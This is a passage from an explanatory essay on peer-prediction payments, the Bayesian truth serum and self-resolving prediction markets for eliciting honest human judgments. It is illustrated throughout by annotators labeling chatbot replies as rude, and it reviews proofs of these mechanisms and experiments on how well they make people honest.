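x is the share of yes answers that one annotator, Ann, gave on some other tasks, and y is the share that another annotator, Ben, gave on a separate set. The term in brackets is the chance that they would agree if each answered independently at random, saying yes at those rates.

The table shows the idea for four replies that Ann and Ben both labeled. The score is how often their reports match on the same reply, minus how often Ann's report on one reply matches Ben's report on a different one. For simplicity, it uses every possible comparison.

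| Ann's reports | Ben's reports | Matches on the same reply | Matches on different replies | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere: yes, no, no, yes | Sincere: yes, no, no, no | 3 of 4 | 5 of 12 | 0.33 |
| Always no: no, no, no, no | Sincere: yes, no, no, no | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 0 |
| Always no: no, no, no, no | Always no: no, no, no, no | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| Swapped: no, yes, yes, no | Swapped: no, yes, yes, yes | 3 of 4 | 5 of 12 | 0.33 |

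Always saying no earns nothing, whether one annotator does it or both. Random answers also earn zero on average.

In the rude-reply example, honest reports match 71.3% of the time on the same reply and 65.1% of the time on different replies, so honest annotators earn 0.061 on average. An annotator who finds a reply rude believes there is a 36.1% chance that Ben will say yes to it, compared with 22.5% for a random other reply. Saying yes therefore earns them 0.136 on average, and saying no loses them 0.136. The company no longer has to know these figures, because it can use the reports on other replies for comparison.

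Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting sincerely is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if annotators differ in ability or change strategy from task to task. They also show that if there is any chance that a trustworthy and competent person is among those reporting on each task, honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the company doesn't know who that person is.

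But their model assumes that every task has a true answer that the company can't see, and that a careful annotator is right with probability p of at least one half. Equally able annotators then earn an average of 2(2p − 1)² × P(yes) × P(no) per task, where the last two terms are the prior chances of each true answer. (The paper's version leaves out the factor of 2.) Someone who guesses has p = 1/2 and earns nothing on average. This model is awkward for opinions. If curt replies really are rude, only 40% of careful readers in the example get them right, which is below the model's minimum of one half.

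Shnayder and colleagues showed that the payment does not depend on a true answer. Their proof uses what they call the Delta matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of signals:

Δ(a, b) = P(Ann has a and Ben has b) − P(Ann has a) × P(Ben has b)

An entry is positive if its pair of signals turns up more often on the same task than on two different tasks. Every row and column sums to zero, so reports that ignore the signal earn nothing. With two possible answers, a positive correlation between people's signals is enough to make honesty the best-paid strategy, tied only with everyone swapping the two answers.

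### Correlated Agreement

With more than two possible answers, subtracting agreement across tasks may not be enough. Suppose annotators rate replies as polite, brusque or insulting, with the following Delta matrix.

| | Polite | Brusque | Insulting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite | +0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Brusque | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Insulting | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 |

If everyone is sincere, average pay is the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. But an annotator who finds a reply brusque earns more by calling it insulting, because that answer is more strongly linked to their own reaction (0.02 against 0.01). If everyone does this, average pay rises to 0.26, and the company can no longer tell brusque replies from insulting ones.

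Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rules this out only if, when one person sees a signal, a peer is less likely than usual to see any different one. Rating scales rarely satisfy that condition, because when one person gives a 2, someone else is more likely than usual to give a 3. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more than three.

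Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, pays for any positively correlated pair of answers, and not only for identical ones:

pay = S(reports on the shared task) − S(reports on two different tasks)

where S is 1 if the pair's entry in the Delta matrix is positive, and 0 otherwise. Sincere annotators then collect every positive entry and none of the negative ones. In the example they earn 0.13 + 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.26. No strategy can earn more, because S only decides which entries count.

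Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. No strategy earns more than honesty, and ignoring the signal earns strictly less, but some dishonest strategies may earn the same. For example, calling brusque replies insulting still earns 0.26, as much as honesty does, so annotators no longer have a reason to lie but have no reason to avoid it either. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly better if no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern of positive entries. Here the rows for brusque and insulting have the same pattern. A five-point scale would meet the condition if each grade were positively correlated only with itself and its neighbors.

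The company has to know which pairs are positively correlated, but not how strongly. If it already knows this, two annotators and three tasks are enough. Otherwise, it can estimate which pairs are positively correlated from the reports, but this requires many tasks and the guarantee is only approximate.

### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a more general approach, which is to pay two annotators according to how much information their reports contain about each other. The standard measure is mutual information. Summed over all pairs of answers, it is

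MI = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the fraction of tasks on which Ann reports a and Ben reports b. If the reports are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and the pay is zero. In the rude-reply example, sincere reports have a mutual information of 0.014, using natural logarithms.

No strategy beats honesty here because Ann cannot make her signal more informative about Ben's by changing it before she reports it, whether she merges answers, adds noise or swaps labels. Swapping labels loses no information, so it ties with honesty again. As *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes, the method allows any relation between people's signals, so the company does not have to know which answers tend to occur together. Other measures of information also work. One of them, half the sum of the absolute entries in the Delta matrix, gives the same average as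 Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment when there are two possible answers and people report honestly.

However, the company has to estimate these probabilities from the reports. With few tasks, the estimate of mutual information tends to be too high, because even random answers usually show some correlation by chance. Shnayder and colleagues say the guarantee holds in the limit of a large number of tasks.

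Kong's later determinant-based version avoids this problem. The company splits the tasks that Ann and Ben share into two batches. In each batch it counts how often both say yes (A), only Ann does (B), only Ben does (C) and neither does (D), and calculates the determinant

A × D − B × C

The pay is the first batch's determinant times the second's. If either annotator always says no, both determinants are zero.

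Suppose Ann says yes with probability u when she finds a reply rude and with probability v when she does not. Compared with honesty, this multiplies each expected determinant by u − v, and her expected pay by (u − v)². That factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if she always reports her true judgment or always reports the opposite. This holds for any strategy Ben uses, as long as his reports contain some information, so honesty is a best response to dishonest peers as well as honest ones, which is more than an equilibrium requires. Each batch needs only as many tasks as there are possible answers, so two are enough for a yes-or-no question.

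### What the multi-task guarantees assume

All these payments treat the tasks as interchangeable before anyone reads them and rely on annotators not coordinating their answers by task position. If Ann and Ben both said yes to the first reply in each batch of two and no to the second, without reading either, they would earn the highest possible pay under the determinant rule. Shnayder and colleagues address this by showing each person the tasks in a different random order. With random ordering, an annotator who varies their strategy across tasks expects the same pay, under payments like theirs and Dasgupta and Ghosh's, as one who uses the average of those strategies on every task. Kong's argument for the determinant rule assumes that each annotator uses the same strategy on every task.

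Random order does not help if annotators coordinate on something in the replies themselves. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this objection to Gao and others. Suppose that half of all replies are shorter than ten words, and Ann and Ben call exactly those replies rude. They always match on the same reply and match half the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives them 0.5 on average, compared with 0.061 for honest annotators. The mathematics guarantees only that nobody can do better with the signal the company had in mind. A reply's length is a different signal, and it is easier to observe and agree on.

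Even without coordination, annotators may find it hard to notice that honesty pays. Payments in the example vary so much that an annotator would need about 460 independently scored replies before their average pay for honest answers was two standard deviations above zero. Miller and colleagues expected few people to check the mathematics and thought companies would need outside experts to vouch for it. Lehmann's review found little evidence, most of it weak, that such payments make people more truthful in practice.

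The guarantees also concern average scores, so they can fail if the company pays bonuses to the top scorers. Zhang and colleagues point out that under the peer truth serum, an annotator has the best chance of getting the highest score on a question by always giving the rarest answer. In the rude-reply example, an annotator who always says yes gets the top payment 22.5% of the time, while a sincere one gets it only 8% of the time. The company can instead use each score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues suggested for people who dislike risk. Any annotator who prefers winning to losing then wants the highest expected score. But the lottery makes payments more random, so the reward for careful work is even harder to see.

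## How does the Bayesian truth serum score an opinion, and has it made people more honest?

A company that uses peer prediction to pay for judgments of a single reply must know in advance how common each kind of reply is and how people react to it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in the journal *Science* in 2004, is a payment method that gets this information from the annotators. It asks each person two questions about the same item, such as "Is this reply rude?" and "What percentage of people will say yes?" An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people forecast, even if most people gave the other answer.

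### The two parts of the score

As Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, sets it out, a person's total is the sum of a score for the answer and a score for the forecast:

information score = log(actual share of your answer / geometric mean of the forecasts for that answer)

forecast score = sum over all answers of [actual share × log(your forecast / actual share)]

The geometric mean of n forecasts is the nth root of their product. The forecast score is a proper scoring rule, equal to zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

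In the rude-reply example, people who find a reply rude forecast that 36% of answers will be yes, and everyone else forecasts 19%. If a large crowd answers both questions sincerely, the information scores (in natural logarithms) are as follows.

| Kind of reply | Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of forecasts | Information score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curt | Yes | 40% | 24.2% | +0.50 |
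| Curt | No | 60% | 73.9% | −0.21 |
| Plain | Yes | 5% | 19.2% | −1.34 |
| Plain | No | 95% | 80.5% | +0.17 |

An annotator who finds the reply rude is 89% sure that it is curt, so they expect a score of 0.30 for saying yes and −0.17 for saying no. Someone who does not find it rude thinks there is a 39% chance that it is curt, and expects −0.63 for yes and 0.02 for no. Both expect to score higher by answering sincerely. The first annotator expects 64% of people to disagree with them, which was a reason to lie under output agreement but is not under the Bayesian truth serum.

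If the two parts of the score count equally, the whole group's scores always add up to zero. If everyone says no to everything and forecasts that everyone else will too, each person scores zero, which is also the average in an honest group. This improves on Miller and colleagues' quadratic payment, under which the lazy group earned more, but the honest group still has to do the extra work of reading the replies. Prelec proved that in an infinitely large crowd, honesty is the only strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates alone does worse), apart from those in which everyone swaps the labels. Lehmann cites work showing that the serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

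### Why a person's own view is evidence

An annotator who finds the reply rude thinks 36% of annotators will say yes. She knows that those who don't find it rude will forecast 19%, so the average forecast will be below hers, and she should expect yes to be more common than the crowd forecasts. An annotator who doesn't find the reply rude thinks 81% will say no. He knows that those who do find it rude will forecast only 64%, so he expects no to be more common than forecast. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare this to an exam in which two students give different answers to a question. They can't both be right, but each does best by writing down the answer they believe.

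The Bayesian truth serum requires people to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and there is good reason to think they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists named this the false consensus effect and at first treated it as an egocentric mistake. Robyn Dawes later argued that it is a reasonable inference from a sample of one.

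The serum also needs a common prior, because the argument assumes that forecasts differ only where reactions differ. Suppose an annotator finds a reply rude but has always thought her colleagues thick-skinned. She believes that only 15% of them will say yes, and that their forecasts will average 24%. She then expects log(0.15/0.24) = −0.47 from saying yes and log(0.85/0.76) = 0.11 from saying no, so she expects to score higher by lying. A common prior excludes this case, because people with the same reaction would then make the same forecast. Weaver and Prelec admit that the forecasts of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. The problem is worse in populations that disagree about values.

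### Versions for small groups

Prelec's proof assumes a crowd so large that no single person's answer changes the share of people giving each answer. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with only three people in which the serum rewards lying. Someone whose honest answer is yes, and who thinks each of the others is 76% likely to say yes, expects a total score of −0.45 from answering honestly and 0.30 from lying. In a very large crowd, the same person would expect 0.19 from answering honestly and −0.24 from lying.

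The problem comes from how the formula counts answers in a small group. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, it adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the real answers. With three people, each comparison uses only one real answer, so the measured share of yes cannot exceed two thirds. If people correctly forecast that 76% will say yes, yes then looks surprisingly rare.

Witkowski and Parkes's version works for any group of three or more. To score Ann's answer, the company raises Ben's forecast if Ann said yes, or lowers it by the same amount if she said no. That amount is the smaller of the forecast and 100% minus the forecast. The company then scores the adjusted forecast against Carol's answer with the quadratic rule from the earlier examples.

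Suppose Ben does not find the reply rude and forecasts 19%. If Ann says yes, this becomes 37%, and if she says no, it becomes 0%. If Ann finds the reply rude and knew that Ben didn't, she would think there was a 34% chance that Carol says yes, which is much closer to 37% than to 0%. Ann doesn't know Ben's reaction when she answers, but the same reasoning holds for either one. Finding the reply rude always gives her a reason to forecast higher than Ben, and the quadratic rule gives a higher expected score to whichever forecast is closer to her belief. Averaged over Ben's possible forecasts, Ann expects to score 0.73 if she says yes and 0.64 if she says no. If she did not find the reply rude, she would expect to score 0.79 with yes and 0.81 with no.

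Ann receives a separate quadratic score for her own forecast. Payments are never negative, whereas under the original formula someone who forecasts 0% or 100% can lose an unlimited amount. The method handles only questions with two answers, though Lehmann lists a later version by Radanovic and Faltings that allows more.

Choice matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2019, is easier to explain to respondents. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) describes the basic version, in which each person again gives an answer and a forecast. The pay is a weighted sum of the person's own forecast score and the average forecast score of everyone who gave the same answer. People therefore want to be grouped with those whose forecasts they trust. If Ann finds the reply rude, her own forecast is 36%. Saying yes groups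 her with people who made the same forecast, and she expects them to score 0.769 under the quadratic rule. Saying no groups her with people who forecast 19%, and she expects them to score 0.738. These figures are the same as under Miller and colleagues' payment because the forecast is the same, though it now comes from the other people who said yes instead of from the company's calculation.

The second question need not be a forecast, as long as people who agree on the first question tend to agree on the second. Zawojska and Krawczyk used this to ask residents of Warsaw how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces. Adapting a suggestion from the inventors, they then asked what respondents would pay for something actually for sale. The researchers may replace a respondent's price with that of someone who gave a similar answer about the tax, so anyone who misstates the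 tax they would pay risks buying at a price set by someone with different preferences.

People in the choice-matching group stated significantly higher amounts than people who answered without an incentive. Zawojska and Krawczyk think this may count in the method's favor, because people asked an open question about a tax may understate what they would pay if they expect their answer to set their bill. But people may also overstate it to get the panels built. The experiment compared only these two groups, and neither group paid the tax, so it can't show which group's amounts were closer to the truth.

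### The surprisingly popular answer

The serum's scores also reflect what each person knew. Prelec shows that in the honest equilibrium, each person's total equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. For a curt reply, someone who finds it rude scores 0.50 in total and someone who doesn't scores −0.33. The gap of 0.83 is the logarithm of 0.89/0.39, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the reply being curt.

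In a 2017 *Nature* paper, Prelec, Seung and McCoy turned this into a rule for choosing an answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people forecast, rather than the most popular one. In their best-known example, Americans judge whether certain cities are state capitals.

| Statement | Said yes | Average forecast of yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania | 67% | 77% | No |
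| Columbia is the capital of South Carolina | 64% | 59% | Yes |

Both surprisingly popular answers are correct, although the majority was wrong about Philadelphia. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have fixed that error, because both sides were equally confident. But people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also tend to know that many others will get it wrong, so they expect to be in the minority. People who think it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement.

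The rule is harder to justify for opinions. In the rude-reply example, 40% of people find a curt reply rude and the average forecast is 26%, so the rule labels curt replies rude even though 60% of the crowd disagrees. The 40% may simply have different standards, whereas on a factual question, such as the location of a capital, a minority might know something the majority doesn't. Prelec distinguishes questions that have one true answer for everybody from questions whose true answer depends on the person, such as how you would vote in a referendum. A company that labeled its training data by this rule would be assuming that whether a reply is rude has one true answer for everybody.

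### Do people stop claiming to know invented names?

It is hard to test whether a payment makes people more honest about their opinions, because the researcher doesn't know the honest answers. Weaver and Prelec dealt with this problem by asking people whether they recognized various names and terms, a third of which were made up. Anyone who claimed to recognize "Michail Stoika", an invented world leader, was lying, careless or confused.

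In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses went through 72 items, saying whether they recognized each one and what share of other people would claim to. One set of participants was told that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top-scoring third of the set would get $25 each. In the other set, a randomly chosen third got $25 each. Half of each set could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

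The second experiment, run online with 117 students, was stricter. People in the serum groups earned $1.50 per point of their information score and saw after each item what both possible answers had earned. The bonus for claiming to recognize an item rose to 25 cents. The table shows the share of items that people claimed to recognize.

| Group | Real items, first experiment | Invented items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment | Invented items, second experiment |
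| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No serum, no bonus | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Bonus only | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Serum only | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The bonus more than doubled false claims, and the serum almost entirely canceled that effect. The serum also reduced false claims when there was no bonus, partly by making people more careful. In the first experiment, people in the serum groups spent almost a minute longer on the survey. In the second, someone in the group with both incentives would have earned less by lying. Claiming to recognize everything would have earned them about 8 cents per item, while people in that group actually earned 35 cents.

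Even with the incentive, many people claimed to recognize a few of the invented items, including the grammatical term "interjunction" (54%) and the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* (43%). Weaver and Prelec think that many of them sincerely mistook these for the real things they resemble. Paying people to be honest cannot correct this kind of mistake, because they are already reporting what they believe.

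In a later experiment with 70 people, Weaver and Prelec compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups also earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. The oath group claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items and the serum group 21%.

The scores may also help identify unreliable respondents after a survey. In the second experiment's serum-only group, people with higher total information scores tended to claim to recognize a smaller share of the invented items (correlation −0.60). One of the three lowest scorers claimed to know *The Deli*, a film that never reached US theaters, but not *The Big Lebowski*. Prelec reports a similar pattern in an unpublished pre-election survey of about 4,500 Americans. The stated intentions of the lowest-scoring fifth poorly predicted what they later said they had done.

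### Donations, misconduct and health

Recognizing a name is a matter of fact. Questions about giving money to charity are closer to value judgments, and researchers can compare what people say they would do with what others do when the money is real. In Weaver and Prelec's last experiment, people voted on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency, with the majority's decision applying to everyone. One group's vote was real. The others voted hypothetically, and the serum was used to score some of their answers.

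Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, had earlier run a similar test with students in China. It included two votes on a donation of 30 yuan (about $4.50), one for disaster-relief tents and the other for a legal hotline for pollution victims. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, reports the results of each vote separately. Lee then ran a new online vote with 380 people on a $5 donation to a children's cancer hospital.

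| Vote | Real money | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the serum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arts agency (Weaver and Prelec) | 44% | 76% | 47% |
| Disaster tents (Barrage and Lee) | 48% | 79% | 77% |
| Pollution hotline (Barrage and Lee) | 32% | 83% | 55% |
| Children's cancer hospital (Lee) | 30% | 61% | 45% |

People overstated their generosity in all four votes. The serum removed nearly all of the excess in the first, almost none in the second, and about half in the others. Averaged over Barrage and Lee's two votes, 40% of people donated real money, 81% said they would, and 66% said so under the serum. Weaver and Prelec's result is the most impressive, but it comes from 114 people in four groups, an average of fewer than 30 per group. With groups that small, a 20-point gap between real and serum votes could easily have gone undetected.

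Lee suspects that the cause matters. Refusing to help sick children or disaster victims damages a person's self-image more than refusing to fund the arts, so people may convince themselves that they would give. If so, their hypothetical yes is sincere but mistaken, which is the same obstacle as with "interjunction". The serum did no better in another of Lee's experiments, which asked how much people would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a week. The median was $15.61 when Lee might hold them to their answer, $4.94 when the question was hypothetical, and $5.03 when the serum was added to the hypothetical question.

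Prelec and two colleagues also used the serum in a survey, published in 2012, that asked academic psychologists in the United States about ten questionable research practices. More than 2,000 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay individuals. They told one group that a charity of each person's choice would receive more if that person answered truthfully, and told the other group only that they would make a donation.

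Excluding outright fraud, admission rates averaged 36.6% with the serum and 33.0% without it. They rose most for practices that psychologists found hard to defend. The share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, although that difference could be due to chance. The serum made no difference to admissions of leaving experimental conditions out of a paper, which most psychologists considered defensible. One would expect this pattern if the serum worked by overcoming shame. But there was no record of what the psychologists had done, so the conclusion that the serum made them more honest depends on people rarely confessing to misconduct they did not commit.

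Lehmann describes a 2022 study by Baillon and colleagues that is closer to an ordinary opinion survey. The researchers asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and found no difference between those paid a flat fee and those paid according to the serum. When the researchers preselected one answer, which makes people more likely to give it, the serum group was slightly less swayed. People may have had little reason to lie about these matters, in which case the serum could only make them more attentive.

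### The message or the mechanism?

In nearly all of these studies, researchers told people that honesty would earn them more but didn't explain how the score worked. Weaver and Prelec's instructions described a method "recently invented by an MIT professor" and published in *Science*. The survey of psychologists included a link to the paper but said that "it is not necessary for you to understand how the formula works". Barrage and Lee call their format "faith-based". Prelec has called this approach the intimidation method, and Lehmann uses the same name.

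Lehmann objects that such studies test whether people believe the message. If they do, it makes no difference which formula the researcher uses, or whether there is one. He does consider the message effective, and much better tested than the serum or any other mechanism in his review.

One study he describes comes close to separating the two. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people online to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid extra for heads and high numbers. The message about truthfulness reduced the exaggeration, and showing people their scores after each report added little. The logic of the score can't have made people more honest, because getting heads yourself tells you nothing about how many other people got heads, so the serum's formula gives no reason for honesty in this task.

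Lee's donation vote also suggests that wording matters. He gave another group the same serum, but added a text telling them that people answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and that they were more likely to win the bonus if they answered as if the choice were real. In this group, 29.5% voted to donate, compared with 45.3% under the serum alone and 29.7% with real money. Both serum groups had the same scoring formula, which, as Lee acknowledges, is equally compatible with everyone answering as they would in a hypothetical situation.

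The main exception is Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, in which 27 people answered the 60 items from the second experiment. The instructions did not mention honesty. They said only that pay would depend on a person's own response and those of earlier participants. After each item, people saw what each answer had earned. Overall, they claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier group without the serum and 13% in the group that had heard the message. But they improved as they went along, and over the last 15 items they made fewer false claims than either earlier group, although only the difference from the group without the serum was statistically significant.

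This shows that people can learn from the payments alone that false claims cost money, but not that the serum can make a crowd honest by itself. Weaver and Prelec did not ask these participants for forecasts, so they could not calculate new scores and used the final ones from the second experiment's serum-only group. The payments were fixed before anyone answered, so participants could not affect each other's payments. Most of the people whose answers had set the payments had also heard that honesty pays.

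The score rewards honesty only if most other people are honest. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the bonus-only group in their first experiment, who had an incentive to exaggerate and had not been told about the serum. In that group, claiming to recognize an invented item scored 0.23 on average, while denying it scored 0.08. In the serum-only group, the same false claim scored −0.99. If the payments in the third experiment had been based on answers from people like the bonus-only group, participants might have learned to lie. The mechanism may therefore work because the message persuades enough people to be honest that honesty earns a higher score.

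Honest answers earn more only on average, and only if the serum's assumptions hold and other people are honest too. A company could leave out these conditions when it instructs its annotators, but they may notice. Lehmann points to at least one study in which truthful respondents did not earn the most, and warns that people who discover this may stop trusting the instructions. An annotator who sees scores every day for months has far more chance to discover it than someone who takes a single survey.

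## How can a prediction market pay out when no outcome is ever observed?

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above it, so the price comes to reflect the traders' combined knowledge. Traders can see and build on earlier trades, which respondents to a Bayesian truth serum survey cannot do. These contracts can't be settled without an observed outcome, so a self-resolving market settles its contracts using a price or forecast from inside the market.

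### Paying the closing price

The simplest design pays each contract at the closing price. If "this reply is rude" closes at 30 cents, everyone who holds a contract receives 30 cents. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) contrasts this with an ordinary market, where an informed trader who sees a badly wrong price can bet against the crowd and wait for the outcome, earning more the worse the price is. Under the closing-price rule, a trader who judges the reply correctly but misjudges the closing price loses money. Traders have no fixed value to trade toward, so they may end up betting on what other traders will bet, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

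This also makes manipulation easier. Suppose someone who wants the reply labeled rude pushes the price from 30 cents to 80. In an ordinary market, other traders can sell at 80 cents what they think is worth 30 and collect the difference when the event resolves. Under the closing-price rule, the sellers profit only if the price falls before the close, which depends on other traders expecting it to fall. A manipulator with enough money may be able to hold the price wherever they like.

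Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams nevertheless think that traders might answer honestly. Stock markets never reach a final event either, yet investors look at a company's profits because they expect other investors to do so. In a self-resolving market, the question is the one thing that all traders know the others can see, so they may settle on answering it, which would make the honest answer a focal point in Schelling's sense. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call this the face value hypothesis.

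A 2017 experiment tested the idea with six people and a virtual urn of black and white balls. In each of ten rounds, the six were split at random into two markets of three to estimate the chance of drawing a black ball. Traders received five random draws from the urn, one a minute. One market paid according to the urn's real contents and the other according to its own closing price, and traders knew which kind they were in. Both markets closed at a random moment so that nobody could use a large last-second bet to move the closing price in their favor.

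The two kinds of market usually ended at similar prices. The typical error was 11 percentage points in the self-resolving markets and 18 in the ordinary ones. The difference comes from a single round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when only 28% of the balls were black. Without that round, the error is about 12 points for both.

Twenty markets are too few for a statistical test, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge. When they phoned the six participants two days later, only four could clearly explain how the two kinds of market paid. The other two may have traded the same way in both kinds because they thought the rules were the same. The instructions also told traders in the self-resolving markets that the price represented a judgment about the urn, which may have prompted them to treat it that way. One participant said they couldn't see what else to do but follow the draws.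 Traders probably have nothing else to follow with an urn, but traders judging rudeness could also settle on the company's guidelines or the usual majority view.

Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence*, propose a play-money market that also gives traders a reason to share what they know. It settles by lottery, so if the price closes at 70 cents, each contract has a 70% chance of paying $1. A trader who thinks the price is too low can buy, publish the reasons, and profit if they convince others. They argue that trading this way is an equilibrium if no single trader can distort the final price. But the lottery pays the closing price on average, so it still gives traders no fixed value to trade toward, and it rewards persuasive arguments whether or not they are sound.

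### Scoring traders against the last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a prediction market in which honesty is an equilibrium.

1. The company announces an opening forecast, such as 50%.
2. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds a private signal and states a new forecast. Nobody takes part twice.
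3. After every forecast, the market ends with a small probability α.
4. The last k traders receive a flat fee. The company scores everyone else against the very last forecast, r.

The pay for moving the forecast from "old" to "new" is

pay = r × log(new / old) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − new) / (1 − old)]

Each trader is paid the cross-entropy score of the forecast after their trade minus the score of the forecast before it. The cross-entropy score of a forecast q is r × log(q) + (1 − r) × log(1 − q), where r is the market's final forecast. This is what the logarithmic proper scoring rule would pay on average if the event happened with probability r. Traders therefore earn money by moving the forecast closer to the final one and lose money by moving it away.

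In the rude-reply example, the market could forecast whether the reply is curt or plain. Each trader who finds it rude multiplies the odds that it is curt by 8 (40% divided by 5%), and each trader who doesn't multiplies them by 0.63 (60% divided by 95%). Suppose many others trade after the four in this table and the last forecast is 99%.

| Trader | Finds the reply rude? | Forecast that it is curt | Pay |
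| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 88.9% | +0.55 |
| 2 | No | 83.5% | −0.06 |
| 3 | No | 76.1% | −0.09 |
| 4 | Yes | 96.2% | +0.21 |

Traders 2 and 3 lost money despite being honest, because the reply was curt and most people don't find curt replies rude. They would have gained if the reply had been plain, and they expected to gain on average when they made their forecasts.

Honest traders expect the final forecast to equal their own, on average. Trader 1 puts the chance that the reply is curt at 88.9%, and so puts the chance that the next person finds it rude at 36.1%. If that person finds it rude, the forecast rises to 98.5%; if not, it falls to 83.5%. The average is 0.361 × 98.5% + 0.639 × 83.5% = 88.9%. The same holds for any number of further honest traders. The expected cross-entropy score is highest when a forecast equals the expected value of r, so a trader who could not influence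 r would do best by reporting honestly.

### How a lie can pay, and how later traders undo it

The problem is that traders can influence r, because later traders see their forecasts and believe them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market opens at 50%. The first trader's signal leads to a belief of either 49% or 99%. The second and last trader has only a very weak signal, which multiplies the odds by 0.99 or 1.01. If the first trader believes 49% and reports it honestly, the second trader also reports about 49%, and the first trader's cross-entropy score is −0.693. If the first trader falsely reports 99%, the second trader believes them and also reports about 99%, which raises the first trader's score to −0.055.

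The lie is rewarded because two people who agree on 99% score better than two people who agree on 49%. The opening forecast of 50% scores −0.693 whatever the last trader reports. After subtracting that score, the lie earns about 0.64, compared with almost nothing for an honest report.

Hiding the forecast from the person who scores it does not solve the problem. For example, the company could run two separate markets on the same question and score each against the other. Traders could not mislead the person who scores them, but they would have a reason to move their forecasts toward the common prior, since the other market may lack their information. Each market would also collect only half the information.

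Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by putting enough other people between the liar and the last trader. In the rude-reply example, suppose the first trader doesn't find the reply rude but pretends to. This makes the odds that it is curt nearly 13 times too high. Later traders don't know about the lie, so they never correct it directly, but they do add their own reactions. Suppose the reply is plain, and three of the next 60 people find it rude. The odds that it is curt are then about one in 730 million if the first trader was honest and one in 58 million if they lied, so the last forecast is practically zero either way. With 60 successors, the first trader expects to earn 0.03 by being honest and to lose 0.70 by lying.

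Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general limit on how far a trader's expectation of the last forecast can differ from the trader's own belief when the last trader has k further signals:

shift ≤ ¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the lowest probability that any signal has under either answer, so a small η means that a single signal can be nearly conclusive. The parameter δ measures how much signals reveal. For one trader, it is 1 minus the sum, over all possible signals, of the square root of the product of the signal's probability if the answer is yes and its probability if the answer is no. It is zero if every signal is equally likely under both answers, because the signals then reveal nothing.

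If both parameters are 0.1, the limit is 0.27 after 20 further signals, 0.09 after 30 and below 0.01 after 52. It falls by a constant factor with each signal, but if signals are weak, that factor is close to 1, so k has to be much larger.

A small shift does not guarantee honesty by itself, because a trader must also gain less from misleading the last trader than they lose by stating a forecast they don't believe. That loss is small when two signals lead to nearly the same forecast. For the rude-reply example, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula for strict honesty requires 57 further signals. If the company also wants about 100 scored traders, the researchers recommend ending the market with probability 1/157 after each forecast. Each trader then has about a 31% chance of being among the last 57 and receiving the flat fee.

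Ending the market at random also limits manipulation. If 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, and nobody knows who will be last, the chance that a manipulator sets the final forecast is about 5%. The manipulators' earlier forecasts still mislead other traders, but enough honest traders will correct the effect in the same way.

### What the proof assumes

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium depends on the following assumptions.

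- All traders care only about their average winnings and reason perfectly about probabilities, and they all know this about each other.
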